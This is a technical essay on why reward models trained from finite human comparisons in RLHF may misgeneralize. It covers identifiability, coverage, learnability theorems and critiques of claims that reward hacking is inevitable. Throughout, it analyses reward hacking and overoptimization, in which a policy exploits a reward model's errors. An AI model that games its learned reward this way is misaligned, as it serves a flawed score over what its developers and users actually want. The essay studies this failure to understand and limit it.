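# Finite preference data and the limits of reward-model extrapolation

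## How human comparisons become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though few could write down a formula for a good answer. RLHF turns these judgments into a score that a training algorithm can maximize. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices. The now-standard form of RLHF became popular after a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

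People can compare only a limited number of outputs, so a reward model scores the rest. A reward model is a learned function, fitted to give higher scores to the outputs people preferred. It eventually has to extrapolate, which means scoring outputs unlike any that people compared. If it scores them wrongly even though every label in its data was correct, it misgeneralizes.

Human raters get tired, hold biases, and can be misled by confident falsehoods. They also often disagree with each other; agreement ranged from 63% to 77% in the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. If every rater were honest and competent, any remaining errors would have to come from the limited number of comparisons and from how training uses them.

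### The three steps

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This starting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for acting. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The model writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

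The developer first collects comparisons. For each one, the reference policy produces two outputs for the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer records the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output. Some developers take the outputs from a stronger model instead (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*). The largest dataset built for the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) holds 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, with a large reward model in place of human raters.

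The second step fits the reward model. It needs an assumption about how a rater's choices depend on quality, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each output $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,a)$, a single number that nobody observes. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

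Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Raters split evenly between two outputs of equal reward. A reward difference of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. So even an honest rater sometimes picks the worse output, mostly when the two rewards are close.

Fitting means searching for a function $\hat r$ under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With $a_i^+$ for the preferred and $a_i^-$ for the rejected output in the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons, training minimizes

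$$L(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i^+) - \hat r(x_i,a_i^-)\big).$$

The loss on a comparison is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred output 3 points higher than the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The reward model can score any text, but the loss includes only its scores for the compared outputs in that dataset.

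The Bradley–Terry model is open to doubt. It rules out circular preferences, in which raters prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, but Ye and colleagues cite evidence that people have such preferences. They also report that fitted Bradley–Terry models predict human choices with only about 70% accuracy. Both objections concern the form of the reward model and would hold even with unlimited data. To isolate the effect of finite data, we assume that a true reward exists and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

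In the third step the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to produce outputs that $\hat r$ scores highly. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's own outputs. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

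$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that the reference policy would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this departure. Aouad and colleagues use a closely related objective, in which the policy may move freely within a fixed limit on KL divergence. Developers include the penalty because, according to Casper and colleagues, language models trained this way without it often end up producing nonsensical text.

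An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes the objective. It draws outputs from the current policy, scores them with $\hat r$, makes the outputs that scored better than expected more probable, and repeats the process with the updated policy. A simpler procedure, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Neither procedure involves human raters while it runs. Developers can collect more comparisons between rounds of training, but in the basic process all the comparisons were collected before the policy began to change.

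### Coverage

How well the reward model serves this purpose depends on which outputs it has to score. Coverage is how much probability the comparison data give to the outputs that a policy produces. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) takes the concept from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from a fixed set of past data. If the data come from the reference policy, coverage is complete at the first training step, because the policy being trained is still identical to the one that produced the data. Training then reduces coverage by shifting the policy's probability towards high-scoring outputs, some of which were rare in the data or missing from them.

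Coverage is usually measured using the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability in the data, and by such measures it can become very poor. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF run by Bai and colleagues in which the average probability ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Ratios multiply along the length of a text, so a policy that makes each token of a 250-token answer only about 10% more probable already reaches $e^{25}$. The text may look ordinary to a reader, but the initial policy would almost never have produced it word for word, and whether the reward model scores it correctly depends on how well the model generalizes from similar texts.

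### Why test accuracy says little

The standard test of generalization in machine learning is to keep some data out of training and evaluate the model on them. For a reward model, this means counting how often it ranks a held-out pair the way the raters did. The test reliably measures the error rate on pairs from the same source as the test set, but an optimized policy's outputs come from a different source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs.

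A reward-model error that barely affects test accuracy can have a large effect after optimization. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. A test set of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 outputs, so about one will be of this kind, and the error can lower measured accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice. Optimization could still make these answers half of the policy's outputs.

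*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) demonstrates the effect in a small task where each action is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane. The reward model, a neural network with four hidden units, accurately ranked pairs of points from the initial policy. As the policy moved, the model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward first rose and then dropped. Four hidden units cannot represent a bumpy surface, so the example combines poor coverage with a model that is too simple.

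Reward models for language models are still usually evaluated by their accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the correct answer from four, written mainly by 20 language models. During RLHF, however, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on such benchmarks may mislead when the policy's outputs differ much from the benchmark's.

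*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. The study trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true reward, and optimized policies against the others. Higher accuracy went with better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, the more aggressive of the two. But reward models of similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret, the true reward lost by using a policy other than the best one. Among the top reward models, the relation may even reverse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between their scores on the original RewardBench and the performance of the policies trained on them. Malik and colleagues found that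 scores on their newer benchmark track best-of-n results well, but they caution that using the highest-scoring reward model does not ensure a good model after RLHF.

Poor coverage does not explain all of this. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores, because the training gradient is then close to zero. Malik and colleagues found that results were worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test set from outputs the policy model produced before optimization, accuracy did not become a consistently better predictor of policy performance. This does not count strongly against the coverage explanation, which concerns the outputs the model produces after optimization. Another of their results fits that explanation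 rather well. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred answers in the test pairs ranked near the top by true reward, which is roughly where a strongly optimized policy's outputs should rank.

### What "must misgeneralize" could mean

Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that reward models can be poor proxies even when every training label is correct. They class this problem as fundamental because it is "impossible to perfectly represent a distribution with infinite support from a finite sample". The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives nonzero probability.

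"Infinite" is literally wrong for a language model with a limit on output length, since the number of possible outputs is finite but combinatorially large, as Song and colleagues remark. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ different outputs of 100 tokens, compared with 600,000 outputs in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. The argument still holds with this correction. The word "perfectly" is a bigger problem because it makes the sentence hard to deny but leaves open how large the errors are and whether the policy ever encounters them. People who say that a reward model "must" misgeneralize may mean any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

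The weakest claim is that some reward function agrees with all the comparisons but is wrong elsewhere. This claim is about which functions fit the comparisons, so we can prove or disprove it mathematically without training a model. It could be true even if training always happened to find the right function.

A second claim is that the reward model training actually produced is wrong about some outputs. To establish this, researchers have to test real reward models on outputs unlike their training data and compare the scores with labels they trust. A single misranked pair would prove the claim, so the useful findings are about how often errors occur, how large they are, and on what sort of output.

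An optimized policy exploits the reward model's errors when it moves towards outputs because the reward model overrates them. Errors on outputs the policy never produces do no harm, and underrating an output only means a missed opportunity. Showing exploitation therefore requires tracking learned and true reward together on the policy's own outputs throughout training. Human raters are too slow and expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold-standard" reward model. It labels the comparisons, a second reward model learns from those labels, and researchers can compute both scores at any point. Much of the later experimental work uses the same setup. Its weakness is that a reward model may learn to imitate another neural network more easily than it would imitate a person.

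The strongest claim is that the policy ends up worse than the reference policy it started from, and only comparing the two can show this. Evidence of overoptimization, which Aouad and colleagues define as the regime where a higher learned reward means a lower true reward, is not enough, because true reward falls from a peak and may stay well above its starting level. Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize text. Their gold-standard model scored the reference policy's summaries above the dataset's 17.8% of the time, which rose to 62.9% after ordinary PPO training. It reached 73.6%, without new labels, when they refitted the reward model during training and gave more weight to the existing comparisons that resembled the policy's current outputs. Ordinary training therefore made the policy far better than it was at the start, but still fell well short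 of what the same comparisons could support. In a separate single run, changing only the KL penalty and keeping the original reward model produced about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the reward model's errors.

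## What a finite set of comparisons can determine

A reward function can fit every comparison and still be wrong about other outputs. How wrong it can be depends on which outputs the raters compared and which reward functions the developer treats as possible. Even with unlimited data, more than one reward function would fit the comparisons.

### Unlimited comparisons

Choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model depend only on reward differences, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the rewards themselves. If raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, its reward is higher by about 1, but the two rewards could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Adding a constant to the rewards of all outputs for a prompt does not change the choice probabilities, and the constant can differ between prompts.

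The constant does no harm in RLHF. It shifts the training objective $J$ equally for every policy, so the best policy stays the same, and best-of-n sampling still picks the same output. It matters only if someone reads the score as an absolute grade, for example to check whether any answer to a prompt is good enough to show a user.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ambiguities about the reward function remain for many kinds of data, and which of them matter. A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce the same data. The ambiguity is tolerable for a given purpose if all these functions lead to the same result.

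In their setting, an agent earns a reward at each step, and raters compare sequences of steps by their total discounted reward. If raters compare every possible pair of complete sequences an unlimited number of times, with Bradley–Terry noise, their choices determine the total for every sequence up to one common constant, but not how that total is divided among the steps. A language model's steps are tokens, so comparisons of whole answers cannot determine which tokens earned the reward.

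The choices also don't determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach in that environment. This becomes a problem if the developer uses the reward in another environment. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the new environment leads to very different states. The learned reward there "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning whatever makes the algorithm favour one function over another when both fit the data. An optimized policy also reaches outputs missing from the data, even without a change of environment.

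A more serious ambiguity arises when no chain of comparisons connects two outputs. Suppose raters compare answer $a$ with $b$ and answer $c$ with $d$, all four written for the same prompt, and prefer $a$ and $c$ 73% of the time. Then the reward for $a$ is 1 higher than for $b$, and the reward for $c$ is 1 higher than for $d$, but nothing in the data relates one pair to the other. The rewards $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, $(1, 0, 101, 100)$ and $(1, 0, -99, -100)$ all fit perfectly. More labels on the same two pairs would not resolve the ambiguity, but enough comparisons of $b$ with $c$ would, because reward differences add up along a chain.

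Each group of connected outputs therefore has its own free constant, and these constants affect which output a policy should favour. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that raters compare every pair, which is not true of real preference data. In the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, the comparisons for each prompt form 300 unconnected pairs. A reward model trained on such data can score outputs from different pairs correctly relative to each other only because of how it generalizes.

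Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, provided the noise depends on the reward difference in a known way. A rater who never made mistakes would always prefer the better output, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10, so even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the outputs.

The order of outputs by reward is enough to pick the single best one, but it is not enough for the RLHF objective, which weighs reward against KL divergence. The policy that maximizes $J$ gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$. Suppose there are two outputs, with probabilities 1% and 99% under the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. If the rare output's reward is higher by 1, the best policy produces it 2.7% of the time. If its reward is higher by 10, the best policy produces it 99.6% of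 the time. Noiseless comparisons could not distinguish these cases, because the rare output would always win in both.

The estimated sizes of reward differences are only as reliable as the noise model. If raters prefer one output to another 73% of the time, and a third to a fourth 99.9% of the time, the logistic formula makes the second difference 6.9 times as large as the first. A bell-curve noise model, which is just as plausible, makes it 5.0 times as large. Raters could avoid this dependence by comparing gambles, such as a certain $b$ against an even chance of $a$ or $c$. Consistent choices between gambles determine reward differences up to the unit of measurement, without relying on noise. This is a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Skalse and colleagues apply to reward learning.

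### 1,000 comparisons of 10,000 responses

Skalse and colleagues leave finite datasets to future work. To see what a finite dataset changes, suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses and raters make 1,000 comparisons between them. What can the developer conclude about the responses that no rater saw?

Suppose that there are 10,000 responses, each with its own score, unrelated to any other. A thousand comparisons involve at most 2,000 different responses, so at least 8,000 scores are completely free. Even among compared responses, the comparisons constrain only the differences between scores within a connected group, so each group has its own free constant. The responses start as 10,000 groups of one, and each comparison merges at most two groups, so at least 9,000 groups remain after 1,000 comparisons. Connecting all the responses would take at least 9,999 comparisons, and measuring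 the differences with any accuracy would take many more because the labels are noisy.

Scores that are free to take any value do badly even on the responses that raters compared. If a pair was compared only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. Something other than the data, such as a penalty on large scores, has to keep the gap finite.

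Now suppose instead that the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features of the response, such as its length or the number of sources it cites:

$$r(a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(a) + \theta_2 \phi_2(a) + \dots + \theta_{10}\, \phi_{10}(a).$$

Because the features $\phi_j$ are known, each comparison of $a$ with $b$ gives information about the unknown weights $\theta_j$ through the ten differences $\phi_j(a) - \phi_j(b)$. Suppose the differences from all the compared pairs together span all ten directions, meaning that no nonzero weighted combination of the features takes equal values within every pair. Then only one set of weights matches the raters' choice probabilities. Those weights give the reward difference between any two of the 10,000 responses, including the 8,000 or more that no rater saw.

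With 1,000 noisy labels, the developer can estimate the weights quite well. If the responses in a pair have similar rewards and typically differ by about 1 in each feature, with the differences independent across features, the standard error of each weight is about 0.06. The standard error of the reward difference between two typical responses is then about 0.2.

If the compared responses instead differ by only about 0.05 in the tenth feature, the differences still span all ten directions, but the standard error of the tenth weight rises to about 1.3. The predicted reward for a response 5 units away from the others in this feature could then easily be off by 6. Bounds that depend on coverage generalize this calculation, and they come up again with methods for keeping the policy near its data.

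Casper and colleagues based their impossibility claim on infinite support and a finite sample. The linear case shows that these two facts are not enough to establish it, because ten weights determine the rewards of infinitely many responses just as well as those of 10,000. Noisy labels never determine the weights exactly, but the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so it can hardly be what makes the problem fundamental.

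The assumption about the form of the reward made the difference. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner can represent. Both versions of the example satisfy it if the reward is linear. The class with free scores always contains the true reward because it contains every function, which is also why the data determine very little about that reward.

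If realizability fails, the linear model can be wrong even when its estimate is precise. Suppose the true reward rises with length up to 300 words and falls after that, and every compared response has between 100 and 300 words. A linear model could fit these comparisons perfectly, and more comparisons from the same range would only make its estimate more precise. But it would score a 5,000-word response higher than any of the compared responses.

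A developer can detect some failures of realizability, because a class that is too small often fits the observed comparisons poorly. This failure would not show up, because the linear reward and the true reward agree on every response that raters compared. The developer could switch to a class of curves that may bend somewhere, which would include the true reward. But it would also include curves that bend at 400 words, at 1,000, or never, and the developer could not use the comparisons to tell them apart. So widening the class makes it more likely to contain the true reward but leaves more of the reward undetermined.

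A neural reward model falls between these two extremes. It can represent far more functions than a weighted sum of ten features, but training does not adjust each text's score independently, and similar texts tend to get similar scores. Experiments on trained models are needed to determine whether this leads to the right scores for unfamiliar outputs.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method can do without some assumption about the reward. In a simple form of the theorem, each case is either good or bad, and a learner's accuracy is measured only on cases outside its training data. Every learner has the same average accuracy over all possible labelings of these unseen cases, with each labeling weighted equally.

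If 8,000 responses that no rater has seen are each either good or bad, there are $2^{8000}$ ways to label them. Whatever a learner predicts for a particular response, exactly half of the labelings agree with it. Its accuracy, averaged over all labelings, is therefore 50% on that response and on all 8,000 together. The same is true of a learner that tosses a coin and of one that reverses the predictions of the best available method. A learner that does better than 50% on some labelings must do worse than 50% on others.

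The theorem describes an average over all $2^{8000}$ labelings, but a reward model only has to be right about one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has to fail outside its data, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Nearly all of the labelings have no pattern. In a typical one, adding a comma to a good answer is as likely as not to make it bad. A learner that gives similar answers similar scores does badly on such labelings, but that doesn't matter if human judgments are not like that.

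There is good evidence that human preferences are not a random draw from all possible labelings. For any fixed set of predictions about the 8,000 responses, fewer than one in $10^{69}$ labelings agree with at least 60% of those predictions. If preferences were drawn at random, no reward model would do noticeably better than chance on a large set of new responses. The 70% accuracy that Ye and colleagues report for fitted models is therefore evidence of a pattern among the kinds of outputs that raters usually compare. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern continues among the outputs of a strongly optimized policy.

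The theorem establishes that every learner fails on at least one possible reward. To conclude that a particular reward model must misgeneralize, one would also have to show that the actual reward is one on which its learner fails.

### The alignment dimension

A class of reward functions can be richer than one with ten weights without containing every reward function. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) propose a way to measure when such a class is too rich. Inference-time alignment leaves the policy unchanged and selects among its outputs when a user sends a prompt, as best-of-n sampling does. They ask which classes of reward functions allow a learner to make this selection reliably after seeing a finite amount of data.

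The setting is simpler than RLHF. Each response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the true reward function belongs to a known class $\mathcal R$ (realizability). For every prompt, the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. The training data consist of $m$ slates, each containing a random prompt, $k$ responses from the reference policy, and their correct labels. The learner must then pick a good one from $k$ new responses to a new prompt. A class is alignment learnable if, for any target error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there are finite $k$ and $m$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the learner picks a good response with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The same $k$ and $m$ must work for every reward function in the class, every prompt distribution, and every reference policy that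 meets the condition on $\gamma$.

The measure of richness rests on pairs of responses. Take $d$ prompts $x_i$, not necessarily different, each with two responses $y_i^{(0)}$ and $y_i^{(1)}$. The class $\mathcal R$ alignment-shatters these $d$ pairs if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function in the class calls all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. In symbols, for every string of bits $b_1, \dots, b_d$ there must be an $r \in \mathcal R$ with

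$$r\big(x_i, y_i^{(b_i)}\big) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad r\big(x_i, y_i^{(1-b_i)}\big) = 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

When a class shatters a set of pairs, learning the right choice in some of them gives no information about the rest. The alignment dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

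The two versions of the 10,000-response example have very different dimensions. If each response can be good or bad independently of the others, the class shatters any set of non-overlapping pairs, so the dimension is 5,000. Now suppose a response is good when a weighted sum of its ten features exceeds some threshold. If only one response in a pair is good, it must have the higher weighted sum, so the sign of the weighted difference between their features depends on which one is good. By a standard result, ten weights can produce every combination of signs for at most ten such differences, so the dimension is at most 10.

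Learning is impossible when the dimension is infinite. The proof resembles that of the no-free-lunch theorem but uses only reward functions in the class. Suppose $\mathcal R$ shatters $d$ pairs, and choose the prompts and the reference policy so that all the responses in these pairs are equally likely to appear. The training data contain $mk$ responses, which belong to at most $mk$ of the pairs. A new slate avoids all of those pairs with probability at least $1 - mk^2/d$, which is at least 3/4 when $d$ is more than $4mk^2$. If the slate avoids them, the learner has no information about any response on it. When a coin toss decides which response in each pair is good, the learner then picks a bad one half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8.

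Some reward function in the class must be at least as bad for the learner as this average. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for that function, the learner's error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7. If the dimension is infinite, $d$ can exceed $4mk^2$ no matter how large $m$ and $k$ are, so no finite dataset is enough. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result proves that the learner fails for some reward functions, prompts and reference policies, but not that it fails for human preferences.

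The work gives a procedure that succeeds when the class has finite dimension. The learner first trains a model to pick the good response from a mixed pair, which contains one good and one bad response. Given a new slate, the learner uses the model to compare every pair of responses and returns the response with the most wins. If the model is correct on every mixed pair, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good response.

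The slate also has to contain a good response. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a target error of 5%, eight responses are enough. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it takes 37. The number of training slates that suffices is, leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$m \approx \frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The data requirement grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, so in practice the size of the dimension matters more than whether it is finite. A language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so every class of rewards for it has a finite dimension, including the class of all functions. But with $10^{500}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens, the class of all functions has a dimension of at least $5 \times 10^{499}$, and a guarantee that needs this much data is useless. A class can be learned in practice only if its dimension is small compared with the number of labels that people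 can provide.

Choosing a good response can be much easier than learning the reward. In one example from Hanneke and colleagues, there are infinitely many prompts with two responses each. Under every reward function in the class, the first response is good, while the second may be good or bad independently for each prompt. No finite dataset can determine whether the second response to a new prompt is good, so the reward function is unlearnable. Yet the learner needs no data to choose well. It picks the first response if the slate contains it. Otherwise the slate contains only copies of the second response, which has to be good if anything on the slate is. The alignment dimension is zero. The undetermined reward is harmless here because, like a constant added to all rewards for a prompt, it does not affect what the learner should do.

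The usual method of fitting a reward function and then picking the highest-scoring response can fail on this easy problem. The fitted function may wrongly rate the second response as good for every new prompt, since nothing in the data contradicts this, and the learner may then choose that response. In another example, the responses have a known order, and for each prompt all the responses up to some unknown point are good. Every method that settles on a good-or-bad reward function before receiving the slate fails on this example.

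This is less damaging for RLHF than it sounds, because ordinary reward models give graded scores. In that further example, a score that decreases along the known order would always pick a good response from any slate that has one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded rewards make the method work in general. They also consider pessimism, which here means calling a response good only if every reward function still compatible with the data rates it as good. They show that this works in the same example but fails in another, where no response meets that condition.

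The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of outputs changes. The proof bounds how often the model misranks a pair of responses drawn from the reference policy, then assumes that the new slate comes from the same policy. If the slate came from a different policy that makes some responses up to $C$ times as probable, a pair could be up to $C^2$ times as probable, so the bound on the error rate would grow by a factor of $C^2$. For $C = e^{25}$, as in the run by Bai and colleagues, this factor would be more than $10^{21}$. If the new policy produces responses that the reference policy never would, the proof gives no bound.

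Best-of-n sampling also shifts the distribution of the outputs that users see, but no response can become more than $n$ times as probable as before, because all the candidates come from the reference policy. The theorem covers this shift because it bounds the chance of an error anywhere on the slate, which introduces a factor of $k^2$ into the number of training slates required. The theorem therefore supports selection from a moderate number of outputs, but it does not cover a policy that PPO has moved far from its starting point. If a developer treated the new policy as the reference policy and labeled slates of its outputs, the theorem would apply again. This is one argument for collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

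Ordinary preference data also differs greatly from this setting because raters usually report which of two responses is better, not whether each is good. Hanneke and colleagues describe learning from real-valued rewards and pairwise preferences as a more challenging problem and do not solve it. The setting better fits tasks where a program can check each answer, such as mathematical problems or code, because those labels are binary.

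### Is reward hacking "globally inevitable"?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) contains a much stronger conclusion about finite data. Nayebi claims that reward hacking, which means getting a high measured reward in ways the designers did not want, is "globally inevitable" with large state spaces and finite samples. If this followed from the theorems, it would settle most of the debate about reward models.

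The theorems concern agreement among $N$ agents, some human and some AI, that face $M$ tasks. Each task has $D$ possible states and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about how probable the states are. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until their expected values for each objective differ by at most $\epsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$. In the basic model, the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard even under these conditions, it can only be harder in practice.

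One theorem states that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits. This supports the reasonable advice against aligning a system with too many separate values at once, but it has little to do with unseen outputs.

The claim about reward hacking rests mainly on a result for agents with limited computing power, which learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. Nayebi proves that for any sampling-tree protocol, there is a task and a pair of agents whose beliefs differ by at least $\nu$, such that the protocol needs on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before the agents can exchange their first message. If the beliefs differ by only about $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, the number of samples grows exponentially with $D$.

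The exponential growth comes from this choice of beliefs, and a large number of states alone would not produce it. If 10,000 states are equally likely, random sampling finds all of them after about 98,000 draws on average. The needle construction requires on the order of $e^{10{,}000}$ samples, a number with more than 4,000 digits.

A difference this small also hardly affects the quantity the agents are supposed to agree on. Since the objective lies between 0 and 1, beliefs at a distance of $\nu$ give expected values that differ by at most $\nu/2$. Two agents with the needle beliefs therefore agree on the expected value to thousands of decimal places before they receive any private information. The needle matters only if the system ends up in that state far more often than the beliefs imply, or if the state is so bad that even a tiny $\epsilon$ is too loose once its value is rescaled to lie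 between 0 and 1. A policy trained on a wrong reward could reach the state that often, but the model covers only agreement about expected values and includes nothing optimized against a learned score.

For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi cites a different lower bound, which grows in proportion to $D$. It applies to protocols in which each bit changes beliefs by a limited amount and the agents reach agreement by a particular route. The same work also proves that such agents always agree eventually, after a number of messages that depends on the state space mainly through a term proportional to $D$. That number is manageable for 10,000 states but not for $10^{500}$ possible texts, so Nayebi is right that no learner can feasibly treat every text as a separate state. The version of the 10,000-response example with free scores has this problem, and the linear version avoids it by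 assuming structure. Nayebi accepts this solution, writing that alignment is tractable in principle if developers limit the objectives and exploit the structure of the task.

All three lower bounds also show only that some objectives and some beliefs make agreement resource-intensive. The theorems do not show that this holds for the objectives and beliefs that people and AI systems actually have, which the word "inevitable" would require.

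A weaker version of the claim doesn't depend on this argument. Any finite random sample will contain too few examples of sufficiently rare outputs, some of which may be dangerous. Nayebi sensibly recommends deliberately testing the most safety-critical cases instead of sampling everything uniformly. Poor coverage leads to reward hacking only if the reward model also overrates some of these rare outputs and optimization finds them.

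## How trained reward models score outputs unlike their data

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, but training produces only one. Which one depends on the learner's inductive bias. This bias comes from the reward model's architecture, its pretrained representation, and the training procedure.

A typical reward model is a language model with one extra layer, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The language model turns the prompt and output into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and the extra layer computes a weighted sum of them. This resembles the linear reward with ten features, but it has thousands of features, and training adjusts them along with the weights. Two texts with similar representations get similar scores, even if raters saw neither.

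A reward model that gives each output a single score assumes that people's preferences are not circular, as they would be if people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this kind of model with one that estimates the preference for every pair separately. If a true reward exists and raters label each pair of $K$ responses $n$ times, the single-score model can pool the labels from all $K-1$ comparisons that involve a response, while the pairwise model has only $n$ labels for each pair. The upper bound on the pairwise model's largest error is therefore about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large as the single-score model's, or ten times for 100 responses.

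The pretrained representation determines which texts the reward model treats as similar. Before preference data collection, the language model already has features that distinguish, for example, polite answers from rude ones, and the reward model can reduce its loss quickly by putting weight on them. The training procedure then determines how much these features change. Lin and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and number of passes over the data, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 80.0% and 81.4%. Held-out accuracy therefore gives a developer little basis for choosing between these models, even if they score unfamiliar outputs very differently.

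### Slopes and plateaus

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple feedforward networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so the network as a whole computes a function made of linear pieces. They proved that if one moves away from the origin in any direction $v$, the prediction $f$ approaches a straight line:

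$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network and squared loss, but the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths also became almost perfectly linear just outside the range of the training data.

As a result, these networks extrapolated badly when the true function was quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. This condition is stricter than the one in the ten-feature example, where the differences between compared responses only had to span all directions. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so data on one side do not determine its slope on the other.

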